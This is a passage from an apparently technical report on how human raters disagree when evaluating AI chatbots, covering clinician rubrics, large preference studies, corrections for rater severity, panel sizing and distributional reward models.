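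But the VERA-MH rubric also settles in advance several questions on which the three psychiatrists disagreed. If a chatbot never mentions that it is an AI, the rubric classes this as suboptimal with low potential for harm. Rater C considered such a reply inadequate and Rater A found it acceptable, but under this rubric both would have to give it the same rating. The rubric puts robotic, repetitive replies in the same category. Rater B might find that rating far too mild, having feared that a cold reply would drive a person away for good. A clinician with B's views could apply the rubric correctly, agree perfectly with colleagues and still believe that the chatbot was dangerous.

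That kind of agreement supports the claim that a chatbot meets the rubric, but not the claim that clinicians consider it safe. To measure the difference, researchers could ask clinicians to complete the VERA-MH form and then answer one open question, such as whether they would let their own patients use the chatbot. If they agreed on the form but not on the open question, the rubric would have kept their disagreement out of the data. Neither study included such a question.

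There are good reasons to settle such disputes while writing a rubric. Bentley and colleagues describe how the VERA-MH team drew on clinical guidelines and research, and collected comments from outside clinicians, AI developers and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts. This process is more open than leaving the outcome to whichever raters happen to be on the panel. But the certificate then depends on the authority of the people who wrote the rubric, and the alpha shows only that raters can apply it consistently. Bentley and colleagues warn against using VERA-MH as "a comprehensive certification".

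Even with this rubric, the clinicians sometimes disagreed sharply. They were unanimous on about 75% of the 450 judgements (90 conversations on five dimensions). When two clinicians disagreed, the most common pairing was Best Practice against High Potential for Harm. Based on the published counts, about 7% of all judgements contained this disagreement. One cause is the rule that the worst behaviour determines the rating, because a single item can move a rating from one end of the scale to the other. An auditor would need to read those conversations individually, since an alpha of 0.77 does not show where the disagreements are.

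One psychologist and two counsellors or therapists rated each conversation. In the 113 two-to-one splits, the psychologist dissented alone only 7 times. If each of the three had been equally likely to dissent, the psychologist would have done so about 38 times. The study had only two psychologists, so this difference could reflect their training or simply the two individuals.

High overall agreement can also hide errors in the most important category. Depending on which model was the judge, the automated test missed 15% to 23% of the clinicians' majority ratings of High Potential for Harm. One of these models, GPT-4o, nevertheless had an alpha of 0.81 with the clinicians' majority.

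### What 23,404 people preferred

Studies of clinicians are small because clinicians are expensive. HUMAINE, a project of Prolific, which recruits paid research participants, is much larger. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 language models. Each participant chose a topic and chatted with two anonymous models at once, sending both the same messages for at least three turns. Participants then picked an overall winner or declared a tie, and did the same on four narrower questions, including one on trust, ethics and safety.

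The researchers recruited participants by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, and fitted a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties and gives each group its own adjustments. They then compared each AI model's rank within a group with its overall rank. The average shift was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older group.

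Some of these shifts must be chance, because models of nearly equal strength easily swap places, and Petrova and colleagues note that many of the lower-ranked models are statistically indistinguishable. Even if sampling error produced all of the 1.3 to 1.5 places for ethnicity and politics, age would still account for at least one more place. This comparison is rough because the statistical model smooths the estimates more strongly for traits that seem to matter less. It also adds up the effects of age, ethnicity and politics separately, so it can't detect a preference found only among, say, older Black conservatives.

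A shift in rank between groups is also a poor guide to individual preferences. Suppose 55% of younger people and 45% of older people prefer one model to another. The groups would rank the models in opposite orders, but if they are equally large, age group would explain only 1% of the variance in people's choices, and the other 99% would be within the groups.

Pooling worked well for one claim, about which model people preferred overall. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, and the analysis gave it a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. An auditor could reasonably certify that adults in the two countries, weighted to match the census, on the whole preferred it to the other models tested. This claim is about the whole population, so differences between age groups don't undermine it. It doesn't extend to every age group, since young Americans ranked Magistral Medium first. Other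 models have since overtaken these, but the same reasoning would apply to a newer leader with a similar margin.

HUMAINE offers much less support for a safety certificate. Participants declared a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest either that the models have become similarly safe or that people can't judge safety in this setting. The second explanation is plausible because participants mostly asked for information about subjects such as health, sport and cooking, which gives a model few chances to do something dangerous. Without a tie button, participants would have had to choose a winner, and the results might have looked like a safety ranking.

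People readily picked an overall winner while seeing no difference in safety, so their overall choices must often have rested on something else. The overall ranking is therefore poor evidence about safety, however many people contribute to it. The three authors conclude that unrepresentative samples mislead, and their employer, Prolific, has an interest in that conclusion because it sells access to representative samples.

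### Google's study of 990 conversations

Researchers at Google had already shown how a small panel can hide disagreement about safety. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, a 2022 workshop paper, Aroyo, Díaz and colleagues took 990 conversations between people and a chatbot. They had 40 raters assess each conversation, where most projects would have used three to five. The raters, from India and the United States, answered 24 questions about the safety of the chatbot's last reply. The researchers employed 96 raters for this first round and repeated the exercise four months later with 96 raters, including 19 from the first round.

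In about a quarter of the conversations, the numbers of "safe" and "unsafe" votes were similar, with 15 to 25 on each side. A typical panel could easily miss such a split. If opinion is evenly divided, three randomly chosen raters will all agree one time in four, and about one time in eight they will all approve a reply that half of all raters consider unsafe.

Some differences were related to raters' recorded traits. Americans' ratings were more like other Americans' than Indians', and women's ratings were similar to one another but differed from men's. The two recruitment pools did not differ significantly. But there were only 96 raters, and some combinations of country and pool had just 12, so a few people could have shaped a group's apparent outlook.

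The repeat after four months was an early test of whether raters agree with themselves. Aroyo and colleagues report that 11 of the 19 returning raters contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. They treat this as a serious problem, but the counts are hard to interpret without knowing how many answers each person gave twice. Someone who changed ten answers out of several thousand would be remarkably consistent. The 3,199 contradictions are alarming regardless, because even if that rater repeated all 25 questions for all 990 conversations, about 13% of the answers changed. The sample is too small and self-selected to show how common inconsistent raters are.

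### Traits, outlooks and noise in the PluriHarms data

A more recent dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), records much more about its raters. Each of the 100 raters supplied ten demographic facts and completed questionnaires on values, morality, empathy and familiarity with AI. They all rated the same 150 requests that a user might send to a chatbot, from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). They did not rate a chatbot's replies. The researchers deliberately chose many borderline requests, so the raters probably disagreed more than they would about everyday ones.

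The recorded traits explained only 2.3% of the variance in ratings, while features of the requests, such as a risk to children, explained 27%. People with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm ratings on average, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. When the researchers let traits act in combination, traits explained 6.9% of the variance. But that model used 24 predictors for only 100 people, so some of the increase is probably due to chance.

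Li, Mire and colleagues reply that personal traits could never explain much, because most of the variance comes from the requests. This is a fair point, since a rater's politics cannot explain why a request for a bomb recipe gets a higher score than one for a weather report. But even if the requests accounted for half of the variance, the traits would explain only about 5% of the rest individually, or 14% combined. An auditor who collected all those questionnaires would still know little about why two raters disagreed.

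Raters differ partly because each person's own scores are noisy. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues searched the PluriHarms requests for near-repeats and found seven pairs. The same person's two scores differed by at least 15 points in 36% of cases, but this figure overstates the noise because in four of the pairs one request was more harmful than the other. In the three pairs that the researchers judged equivalent, the two scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

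If all the gaps in the seven pairs were error, the published figures would imply a standard error of roughly 19 points for a single rating on the 100-point scale. The true value is probably lower, since some of the gaps were justified. Averaging over ten raters would reduce the 19 points to about 6, provided their errors are independent. Averaging therefore reduces this kind of inconsistency fairly well, but seven pairs of requests are a small sample for any general estimate.

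Ghafouri and colleagues argue that averaging isn't enough, because inconsistent raters are also more permissive. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Part of this pattern could come from the scale, because a rater who gives nearly everything 90 or more has little room to be inconsistent. Removing inconsistent raters may also exclude careful ones who score mild and serious requests differently. The reversals show how much a verdict can depend on who stays on the panel, but not that the verdict is better after the removals. An auditor also couldn't screen out inconsistent raters in advance, because demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent.

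### What to record about raters

The strongest evidence in these studies that ratings differ with recorded demographics comes from the age groups in HUMAINE, where the samples are large and the shifts clearly exceed those for politics and ethnicity. Google's study also suggests differences by country and gender, but on much weaker evidence. An auditor should therefore record such traits and check the results for each group. But traits explained so little of the variation in ratings in the PluriHarms data that similar scores across groups would not show that raters agree.

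The psychiatrists' disagreement about boundaries is the clearest case of a difference in outlook that an ordinary demographic form would not record. Even professional details might not have predicted it, since Raters A and C, who were the furthest apart, both specialise in child and adolescent psychiatry. The responses to reworded requests in PluriHarms show noise, as do the changed answers in Google's study, although some of those raters may have changed their minds. None of these studies measures all three sources of disagreement on the same outputs, so the evidence does not show what percentage each source accounts for in general.

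Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their clinical framework before they begin, and storing that framework with each rating. This would record some of the hidden context, but a label alone can mislead. Rater A, whose approach they call "safety-first", sounds like the strictest of the three but gave the highest scores overall. To learn how a stated framework affects ratings, an auditor needs people with different frameworks to judge the same replies.

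## Correcting for harsh and lenient raters, and choosing the panel's size

Raters differ in some habits that have little to do with clinical outlook, such as scoring everything a point lower than others do or never using the ends of the scale. An auditor can adjust for these habits with methods borrowed from examination boards, which have long had the same problem with essay markers. The habits also determine how many raters a panel needs, so an auditor can't work that out from the number of ratings alone.

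### The many-facet Rasch model

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply a popular method of this kind, the many-facet Rasch model, to ratings of AI outputs. The model takes each pair of neighbouring scores, such as 3 and 4, and predicts which of the two a rater will give:

ln[P(score *k*) / P(score *k* − 1)] = *θ* − *δ* − *ρ* − *τ*(*k*)

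- *θ* is the quality of the output, which is what the auditor wants to know.
- *δ* is the item difficulty. An "item" here is a criterion, such as coherence, and outputs find it harder to score well on some criteria than on others.
- *ρ* is the rater's severity.
- *τ*(*k*) is the rater's own threshold between the scores *k* − 1 and *k*.

Suppose an answer has quality 1, the criterion has difficulty 0.2 and the threshold between 3 and 4 is 0. For a harsh rater with severity 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.3, so a score that is either 3 or 4 is a 4 about 57% of the time. For a lenient rater with severity −0.5, the right-hand side is 1.3 and the figure is 79%. The software estimates each rater's severity and each output's quality from many such differences.

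The thresholds capture centrality, the habit of staying in the middle of the scale. Suppose one rater has thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 on a five-point scale, and another has them at −3, −1, 1 and 3. Neither is harsher overall. But if an output's quality exceeds the difficulty and the rater's severity combined by 2, the first rater gives a 5 in about 62% of the cases where they give a 4 or a 5, and the second in only 27%. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish therefore measure centrality by the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds.

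As in the Bradley-Terry model, only differences count, so the analyst must choose a zero point, for instance by setting the average severity to 0. Raters must also score some of the same answers, because otherwise the analyst can't tell whether one rater's lower scores come from harshness or from worse answers. The overlap can form a chain, in which one rater shares answers with a second, who shares others with a third.

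Having several ratings per answer doesn't guarantee this overlap. The auditor's 250 raters could have worked in 25 separate panels of ten, each scoring its own 20 answers. Every answer would then have ten scores, as in the file, but no rater would have scored answers from more than one panel. The model could compare severity within a panel but not between panels, unless the developer had assigned the answers to panels at random, so that each panel's set was equally good on average. Spreading each rater's 20 answers across all 500 would avoid the problem without requiring more ratings. The auditor can't find out which design the developer used, or fit the model at all, because the file doesn't identify the raters.

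### Rankings of OpenAI's summarisers

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried the model on data from OpenAI's research on training language models to summarise text. The data contained 6,312 ratings from fifteen trained raters, who scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for coherence, factual accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources. Most were language models, and human writers and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences were included for comparison. Three raters tended to be severe and three lenient, and one of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale.

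T5 had the highest raw average of the language models, followed by a model trained on summaries from the same news source and then by one trained with human feedback. After adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked highest, ahead of T5 and the human writers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw rankings are misleading because some systems had lenient raters, while others had raters who were harsh or favoured the middle of the scale.

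The evidence for that explanation is weak. They could not estimate a single model with the source as an additional facet, so they fitted a separate model to each of the 19 sources, and each model has its own zero point. Suppose two sources produce equally good summaries but one has much harsher raters. If each model sets the average severity of its own raters to 0, the source with the harsher panel will appear to have worse summaries. The adjustment then removes differences among raters within a panel but not the difference between panels, which is what distorts the ranking. The separate zero points also make it hard to interpret another finding, that a rater's severity varied from one source to the next.

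Part of the reordering also appeared in a simpler model with no rater terms, where the human-feedback model in third place had already overtaken the one in second, so rater severity can't explain that change. According to the paper, most raters also scored all 19 summaries of each article they judged. If so, much the same raters scored every system, and severity would have lowered all the raw averages about equally. The published counts don't quite fit this, since 639 articles with 19 summaries each make 12,141 summaries, almost twice the number of ratings. Either way, only 371 summaries had scores from at least two raters, which is little overlap for 15 people.

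A better test would fit one model to all the summaries, with a single severity for each rater, and then average the estimated quality by source. Each summary comes from one source, so its quality already includes the source's effect. An extra facet for source would be redundant, which may be why the larger model failed. Without such a test, the study shows that the choice of statistical model can change a ranking, but not that the adjusted ranking is more accurate. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call it a proof of concept.

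### A reviewer who was strict on some criteria only

Better evidence on severity comes from Zara, an AI agent that conducts live video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Zhang and Esposito (2026) analysed 2,611 interviews recorded from March to August in their October working paper, *Reliability of AI Agents*. The firm's reviewers had scored the interviews in 14 batches on nine families of criteria, such as delay, freezes and conversation structure. Reviewer A took part in every batch. Reviewer B joined in May and scored roughly half of each batch from then on, and a third reviewer helped with one batch. Because A and B scored interviews from the same batches, Zhang and Esposito could separate B's severity from changes in the agent, provided that neither reviewer systematically got the harder interviews.

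The batch explained only 1.4% of the variance in an index of the nine families. When Zhang and Esposito added the reviewer, this rose to 16.2%. Reviewer B gave scores 0.79 standard deviations lower on the index than reviewer A, and B's arrival hid most of the agent's improvement between 9 May and 10 August, which was 0.48 standard deviations after adjustment but only 0.13 in the raw average. The index also rose in reviewer A's scores alone, which need no adjustment.

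However, B was stricter on some things than others. B scored 1.40 standard deviations lower than A on latency but only 0.13 lower on conversation structure, and the two agreed on freezes. Zhang and Esposito explain this by the kind of judgement involved, since how long a pause is too long is a matter of degree, whereas a video either froze or didn't. B was more lenient than A on the most serious failures, flagging them 2.2 percentage points less often within the same batches.

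A single leniency correction can't fix this pattern. If the firm added 0.79 standard deviations to all of B's scores, they would still be about 0.6 too low on latency and would now be almost 0.7 too high on conversation structure. Engineers might then spend their time on delays while faults in conversation structure, the most common kind, looked rarer than they were. The correction would also do nothing about the serious failures that B let pass. A single correction would also fail for the psychiatrist who was strictest on boundaries and most lenient on harm. The Rasch model above has the same weakness because it gives each rater one severity for all criteria. An auditor needs a separate severity for each rater on each type of criterion, and enough overlapping ratings to estimate it.

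Any adjustment also has to use someone's scale. Zhang and Esposito report the agent's progress on A's scale and acknowledge that the data can't show whether A or B is right about the agent. The choice of scale hardly matters for a trend, but an agent could pass on A's scale and fail on B's with the same pass mark.

### Drift in the raters' standards

The adjustment assumes that a reviewer's severity stays constant. Zhang and Esposito checked this by comparing A and B in each of the nine batches that both scored. The gap ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, which is more variation than chance would easily produce (p = 0.015), but it showed no trend. One severity figure for B is therefore good enough to follow the agent over several months, but not to judge a single batch.

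If A and B had both become stricter at the same rate, the gap between them would not have changed, and the drift would have hidden some of the agent's improvement. Similar drift may have affected the reviewers' overall impressions of the interviews, scored from 1 to 10, which rose by only 0.034 standard deviations a month (standard error 0.033), while the index of specific criteria rose by 0.102. Perhaps the reviewers had come to expect more, or the improvements made little difference to the interview as a whole.

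Reference recordings mixed into every batch would reveal any drift the raters share. Evidence from outside the panel helps too. Support tickets about Zara's interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues, which suggests the agent did improve, although the mix of job applicants also changed. Automated judges can drift in the same way, so Zhang and Esposito advise treating each new version of a judge as a new rater.

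### Why severity models can't repair opposed standards

Correcting for severity shifts all of a rater's scores on a criterion up or down, so it can't change that rater's ranking of the outputs. Suppose one rater gives a blunt reply a 5 and a gentle reply a 1, while another does the reverse. Both raters average 3, so the model estimates that they are equally severe and that the two replies are equally good, which neither rater believes. The model corrects for violations of only one of the six assumptions about raters set out earlier, that they all use the scale the same way.

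Removing or retraining unusual raters doesn't solve the problem either. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging raters below the 2.5th or above the 97.5th percentile for severity or centrality. With 250 raters, this rule flags about 12 people on each measure even if nobody has made a mistake. If a few panel members have survived a suicide attempt and therefore judge careless answers more harshly, the rule might select them for retraining. The rule makes more sense for essay markers, whose employer wants them all to apply one rubric the same way.

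Even a simple difference in severity may contain information about harm. Niu, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Bias and Reliability in AI Safety Assessment*, fitted a many-facet Rasch model to 36,400 safety ratings of AI-generated conversations. They report detection rates of 39.1% for Asian raters and 28.7% for White raters, and treat the gap as a racial disparity. Adjusting for the gap would correct an error if Asian raters saw problems that weren't there, but would remove some of the evidence of harm if White raters overlooked real problems. The rates alone don't show which happened.

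### What 5,000 ratings from five raters are worth

Differences in raters' severity also affect how precise an average is. Suppose each of five raters scores 1,000 different answers, and the auditor wants to estimate the average score that raters in general would give. Each rating is the sum of that general average, the rater's own tendency and everything else. Let the total variance of the ratings be 1, with 0.16 due to raters' tendencies and 0.84 to everything else. The 0.16 is realistic, since adding the reviewers explained about 15% of the variance in Zara's scores.

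If all 5,000 ratings were independent, the variance of their average would be 1/5,000. The standard error would be the square root of that, 0.014, and the 95% margin would be 1.96 × 0.014, or about 0.03. But the ratings contain only five raters' tendencies, each repeated 1,000 times. The repetitions don't cancel anything out, so the variance from raters shrinks only with the number of raters:

variance of the average = 0.16/5 + 0.84/5,000 ≈ 0.0322

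The standard error is therefore about 0.18 and the 95% margin about 0.35, more than ten times the naive figure.

More answers reduce only the second term, which is already tiny. With an unlimited number of answers, the margin would still be 1.96 × √(0.16/5), which also rounds to 0.35. More raters make a large difference, even if the total number of ratings stays at 5,000:

| Raters | Ratings per rater | 95% margin | Number of independent ratings that would be as informative |
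|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.35 | 31 |
| 25 | 200 | 0.16 | 152 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.08 | 566 |
| 250 | 20 | 0.06 | 1,238 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 0.03 | 5,000 |

The last column is 5,000 divided by 1 + (*m* − 1) × 0.16, where *m* is the number of ratings per rater. The naive margin is correct only in the bottom row, where each rater gives one rating.

If several raters score the same answer, as in the auditor's file, the average has a third source of variance, which is the variance in the answers' quality divided by the number of answers. With 500 answers and a quality variance of 0.3 out of a total variance of 1, the margin for 250 raters rises from 0.06 to 0.07. If the scores have a standard deviation of about one point, the auditor's mean of 4.26 would be safely above a pass mark of 4. With five raters, the interval would run from 3.91 to 4.61, which includes the pass mark, so the chatbot might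 fail.

Even a margin of 0.35 is optimistic for five raters, because the auditor would rarely know the rater variance in advance. An auditor who estimates it from the five raters has to replace 1.96 with 2.78, the value from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which widens the margin to about 0.50.

These margins apply to claims about raters in general. If a certificate covers only the average approval of five named experts, their tendencies are part of what is being certified, so they add no error and the margin is again about 0.03. When the same five people score two chatbots, each rater's severity cancels out of the comparison, but raters may still differ about how much better one chatbot is. If that gap has a variance of 0.04 across raters, the margin for the comparison can't fall below 1.96 × √(0.04/5), or about 0.18, however many answers they score.

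### More outputs or more raters per output

A fixed budget of ratings can cover many outputs with a few raters each, or fewer outputs with more raters each. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) studied this choice by simulation. It compares two systems that assign labels, such as "safe" or "unsafe", in place of human raters. For each output, the simulator uses a distribution fitted to real ratings to draw the chance that a person would choose each label. System A chooses labels with those same chances, while system B's chances are partly random noise. A is therefore better by construction, and the simulation shows how many ratings a significance test needs to detect the difference. The simulations covered budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 raters per output.

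The best way to divide the budget depended on how success was measured. Accuracy measures whether a system's most common label for an output matches people's most common label. With 30% noise in system B, one or two raters per output were best in four of the five sets of ratings. For a measure that compares the full distribution of labels, the best number was between 40 and 240 raters per output, with total budgets of only 250 to 1,000 ratings.

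Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) ran a related simulation with numerical ratings in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* and found that far more ratings were needed. For each output, they drew a mean and a spread, then drew individual scores around that mean. System A's scores again followed the human distribution, and system B's departed from it slightly. Five to ten ratings per output were too few for many common measures. With 1,000 outputs, a test based on the average error needed at least 25 raters per output, or 25,000 ratings in total. When the budget was fixed, using more raters per output, up to 100, could make the test more sensitive. But when the measure counted only the outputs on which A beat B, extra outputs helped more than extra raters.

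Korn and Welty (2026) say in *Building better AI benchmarks*, Google's summary of *Forest vs Tree*, that three to five raters per output are often too few, that more than ten are often necessary and that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough. The size of the difference each test had to detect partly explains the gap between the 1,000 and the 25,000. The 1,000 comes from a system B with 30% noise, while Homan and colleagues mostly used departures of 0.05 and 0.1, although the two simulators define these quantities differently. An auditor therefore has to decide how small a difference matters before adopting either number.

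The small budgets also cover very few outputs. For chatbot conversations rated for safety, *Forest vs Tree* found 500 ratings sufficient with 80 raters per conversation, which is only about six conversations. Six are enough in the simulation because noise makes system B worse on every output. A real chatbot may give dangerous advice in only one conversation in 100, and a random sample of six would miss that failure 94% of the time. To find rare failures, an auditor needs many outputs, even if each has few raters.

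### When the same people rate many outputs

Korn and Welty compare the choice to judging a restaurant. Either 1,000 people try one meal each, or 20 people try the same 50 meals. In the second case, the same 20 people's tastes affect every result. The simulations above leave this out because they draw each rating independently, as if different people tried each meal. Homan and colleagues name this as a limitation.

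Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, removed the limitation by resampling real ratings from raters they could track across outputs. In their main dataset, 123 raters had all scored the same 350 conversations. One resampling method drew new raters for each conversation, which discards the record of who rated what, and the other used the same group of raters for all the conversations. The researchers created System B by copying the human ratings and changing a share of the responses at random.

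Keeping each rater's ratings together in the test weakened the evidence of a difference between the systems. With 5,000 ratings and 30% of system B's responses changed, the lowest p-value for accuracy rose from 0.019 to 0.045, just under the usual limit of 0.05. For the average difference between label distributions, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100. When the researchers changed only 20% of the responses, a test that ignored raters' identities detected the difference in accuracy with 25,000 ratings, but a test that kept each rater's ratings together didn't detect it even with 50,000.

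Pandita and colleagues also used a dataset of social media comments in which the same people rated all 20 comments in a batch. Sampling whole batches raised the budget needed for accuracy from 500 ratings to 2,500. That may still be too low, because each comment has only about five raters, and resampling can't add opinions that none of those five people held. When they cut the 123-rater dataset to five raters, its results resembled those for the comments. This suggests that a small panel can make an evaluation look more repeatable than it is.

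All of these studies concern how many ratings it takes to tell two systems apart. An auditor with a fixed pass mark would do better to run a pilot study with enough raters to give a useful estimate of the rater variance, then put that estimate into the formula for the variance of the average.

### Team size and the reliability of an average

Researchers also describe the effect of panel size as a gain in reliability. Wong and Paritosh, in *k-Rater Reliability*, point out that many projects use averaged ratings but report the reliability of single ratings, which is lower. If a single rating has reliability *r*, the standard formula for the average of *k* ratings is

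reliability of the average = *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

In simulations by Niu and colleagues, diverse teams of eight to ten raters achieved reliability above 70%, compared with 62% for smaller, homogeneous teams. They offer this as guidance on building teams, but the comparison changes both size and diversity, so the extra members alone could account for the improvement. If the smaller teams had five members, a reliability of 62% would imply about 25% for a single rater, and the formula would then give 72% for a team of eight that is no more diverse.

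Adding raters also can't reconcile different standards. The three psychiatrists' scores for boundaries had a single-rater reliability of 0.087. By the formula, averaging the scores of 16 such psychiatrists would raise the reliability to 0.60, the conventional threshold for "good". But that average could still be a compromise that matches nobody's standard.

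## Models that predict a distribution of ratings

Some researchers train models to predict the whole spread of opinion about an output, not only its average. Most of this work concerns reward models, which learn from human ratings to score a chatbot's replies during training. A standard reward model gives each reply one score, while a distributional preference model assigns a probability to each possible score.

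### How distributional preference learning works

Siththaranjan and colleagues designed distributional preference learning for anonymous comparisons. Their model treats the utility of a reply as a random draw, because that utility depends on the rater and any other hidden context. The method has two versions.

In the mean-and-variance version, a neural network reads a prompt and a reply *a* and returns the mean *μ*(*a*) and standard deviation *σ*(*a*) of a bell curve. To predict a comparison, the model draws one utility from each reply's curve, independently, and picks the reply with the higher draw. The difference between the draws has mean *μ*(*a*) − *μ*(*b*) and variance *σ*(*a*)² + *σ*(*b*)², so

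P(*a* beats *b*) = Φ( [*μ*(*a*) − *μ*(*b*)] / √(*σ*(*a*)² + *σ*(*b*)²) )

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The loss for each comparison is −log of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice, and training makes the total loss as small as possible.

Suppose reply A has mean 1 and reply B has mean 0.5. If both have a standard deviation of 0.2, A wins 96% of the time. If A's standard deviation rises to 1, A wins only 69% of the time. But a smaller gap between the means would also produce a 69% split, so the model has to infer the spread from many pairs. A reply with a wide spread sometimes loses to replies that are much worse on average and sometimes beats replies that are much better.

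The categorical version doesn't assume a bell curve. The network gives a probability to each of ten evenly spaced utilities from 0 to 1. The chance that *a* beats *b* is the total probability of all combinations in which *a* has the higher utility, plus half the probability of a tie:

P(*a* beats *b*) = Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* *p*(*uᵢ* | *a*) × *p*(*uⱼ* | *b*) × [1 if *uᵢ* > *uⱼ*, ½ if *uᵢ* = *uⱼ*, otherwise 0]

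The training loss is again −log of the probability of the actual choice. Both versions also yield a summary of the whole dataset:

*r*² = variance of the predicted means / (variance of the predicted means + average predicted variance)

The variance of the means is taken across replies. An *r*² of 0.8 means that the recorded features, here the text of the prompt and reply, explain 80% of the estimated variation in utility. The model attributes the other 20% to hidden context. More data will not necessarily shrink that 20%, because it represents differences in how people judge a reply.

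### The test on helpful and harmless replies

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method in 2023 on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, which mix comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness. A model could guess the objective from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness set were attempts to draw out something harmful. To hide the objective, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite objective. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small language model.

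With the mean-and-variance version, *r*² was 0.89 for helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for the mixture. With the categorical version, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions therefore detected the mixing. But 0.53 was the figure for the mixture in one version and for harmlessness alone in the other, so an auditor with one file and nothing to compare it with couldn't interpret the number. The categorical version may also exaggerate the spread, because the researchers stabilised training by slightly rewarding it for spreading out its probabilities, whether or not raters disagreed.

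They also tried using the spread to make reward models more cautious. They took 187 prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply, each with one safe and one harmful reply from ChatGPT and Claude, and counted how often a reward model scored the harmful reply higher. The cautious variants scored each reply by its 0.01 quantile, the utility that only 1% of its predicted distribution falls below. For a bell curve this is *μ* − 2.33*σ*. In the example above, A has the higher mean. But if A's standard deviation is 1 and B's is 0.2, their quantiles are −1.33 and 0.03, so B ranks higher.

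| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful reply | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Mixed | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, scored by mean | Mixed | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, scored by low quantile | Mixed | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by mean | Mixed | 32.1% | 66.2% |
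| Categorical, scored by low quantile | Mixed | 13.4% | 66.2% |

With low-quantile scoring, the categorical model chose the harmful reply in 25 of the 187 pairs, down from 60, and its accuracy on helpfulness did not fall. Both distributional models did worse than the standard one when scored by their means, so the benefit came from the cautious scoring. These rates describe the choices of reward models, and the researchers did not train a chatbot on the scores. The replies came from chatbots that developers have long since replaced.

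Scoring replies by a low quantile can protect a minority from a harmful reply, but it penalises disagreement of any kind, including disagreement caused by enthusiasm. The earlier reply with a passage about free emergency care is valued at −1 by 80% of raters and at +10 by 20%. A bell curve with the same mean (1.2) and standard deviation (4.4) has a 0.01 quantile of about −9, although nobody values the reply below −1. Even with the correct distribution, the quantile is −1, which is lower than the standard reply's 0, so low-quantile scoring would withhold the reply that a minority needs.

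### What an auditor can't conclude from the spread

The formula draws the two utilities independently, but in the data both come from the same rater. Suppose half of all raters are severe and value reply A at 2 and reply B at 1, while the other half are lenient and value A at 5 and B at 4. Everyone prefers A. If the categorical model used the correct distributions, it would sometimes draw a severe rater's 2 for A and a lenient rater's 4 for B, so it would predict that A wins only 75% of the time. The mean-and-variance model would predict 68%. To fit the unanimous choices, training has to narrow the two distributions until they hardly overlap, and *r*² approaches 1. This value implies near-perfect agreement, even though half the raters value both replies at 2 or less and the other half value both at 4 or more.

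More comparisons wouldn't help if the severe raters mark all the other replies down by the same three points. Comparisons reveal a difference between raters only if it affects some replies and not others. The method worked on the researchers' artificial data because raters agreed about all options below 0.8 and split over the rest, so comparisons with the agreed options exposed the split. The independence assumption can also exaggerate disagreement. If the people who like a blunt reply also dislike a gentle one, the gap between the two replies' utilities varies more across raters than it would if the utilities were drawn independently with the correct spreads, and the model has to widen the spreads to fit.

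A low *r*² also can't distinguish stable camps from noise. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* proves that both can produce the same anonymous choices, in which case the fitted model and its *r*² are also the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues count random noise as one form of hidden context, so they don't claim that *r*² separates the two.

The value of *r*² also depends on which replies are in the file. If a developer leaves out the worst replies, the predicted means vary less and *r*² falls, even though raters disagree no more than before.

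Raters don't report a spread, so the model infers one from their choices by assuming that the distribution of ratings has a particular shape and that draws from it are independent. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when the estimated distribution is accurate. They recommend reading the replies with the widest predicted spread, which is sensible because a person can then check whether the spread reflects anything real.

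### Whether predicted spread finds real disagreement

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this on two datasets in which several people judged each pair of replies. In MultiPref, four raters chose the better reply or declared a tie, and said whether their preference was slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each reply from 1 to 5. The researchers trained models based on Llama-3-8B and evaluated them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset.

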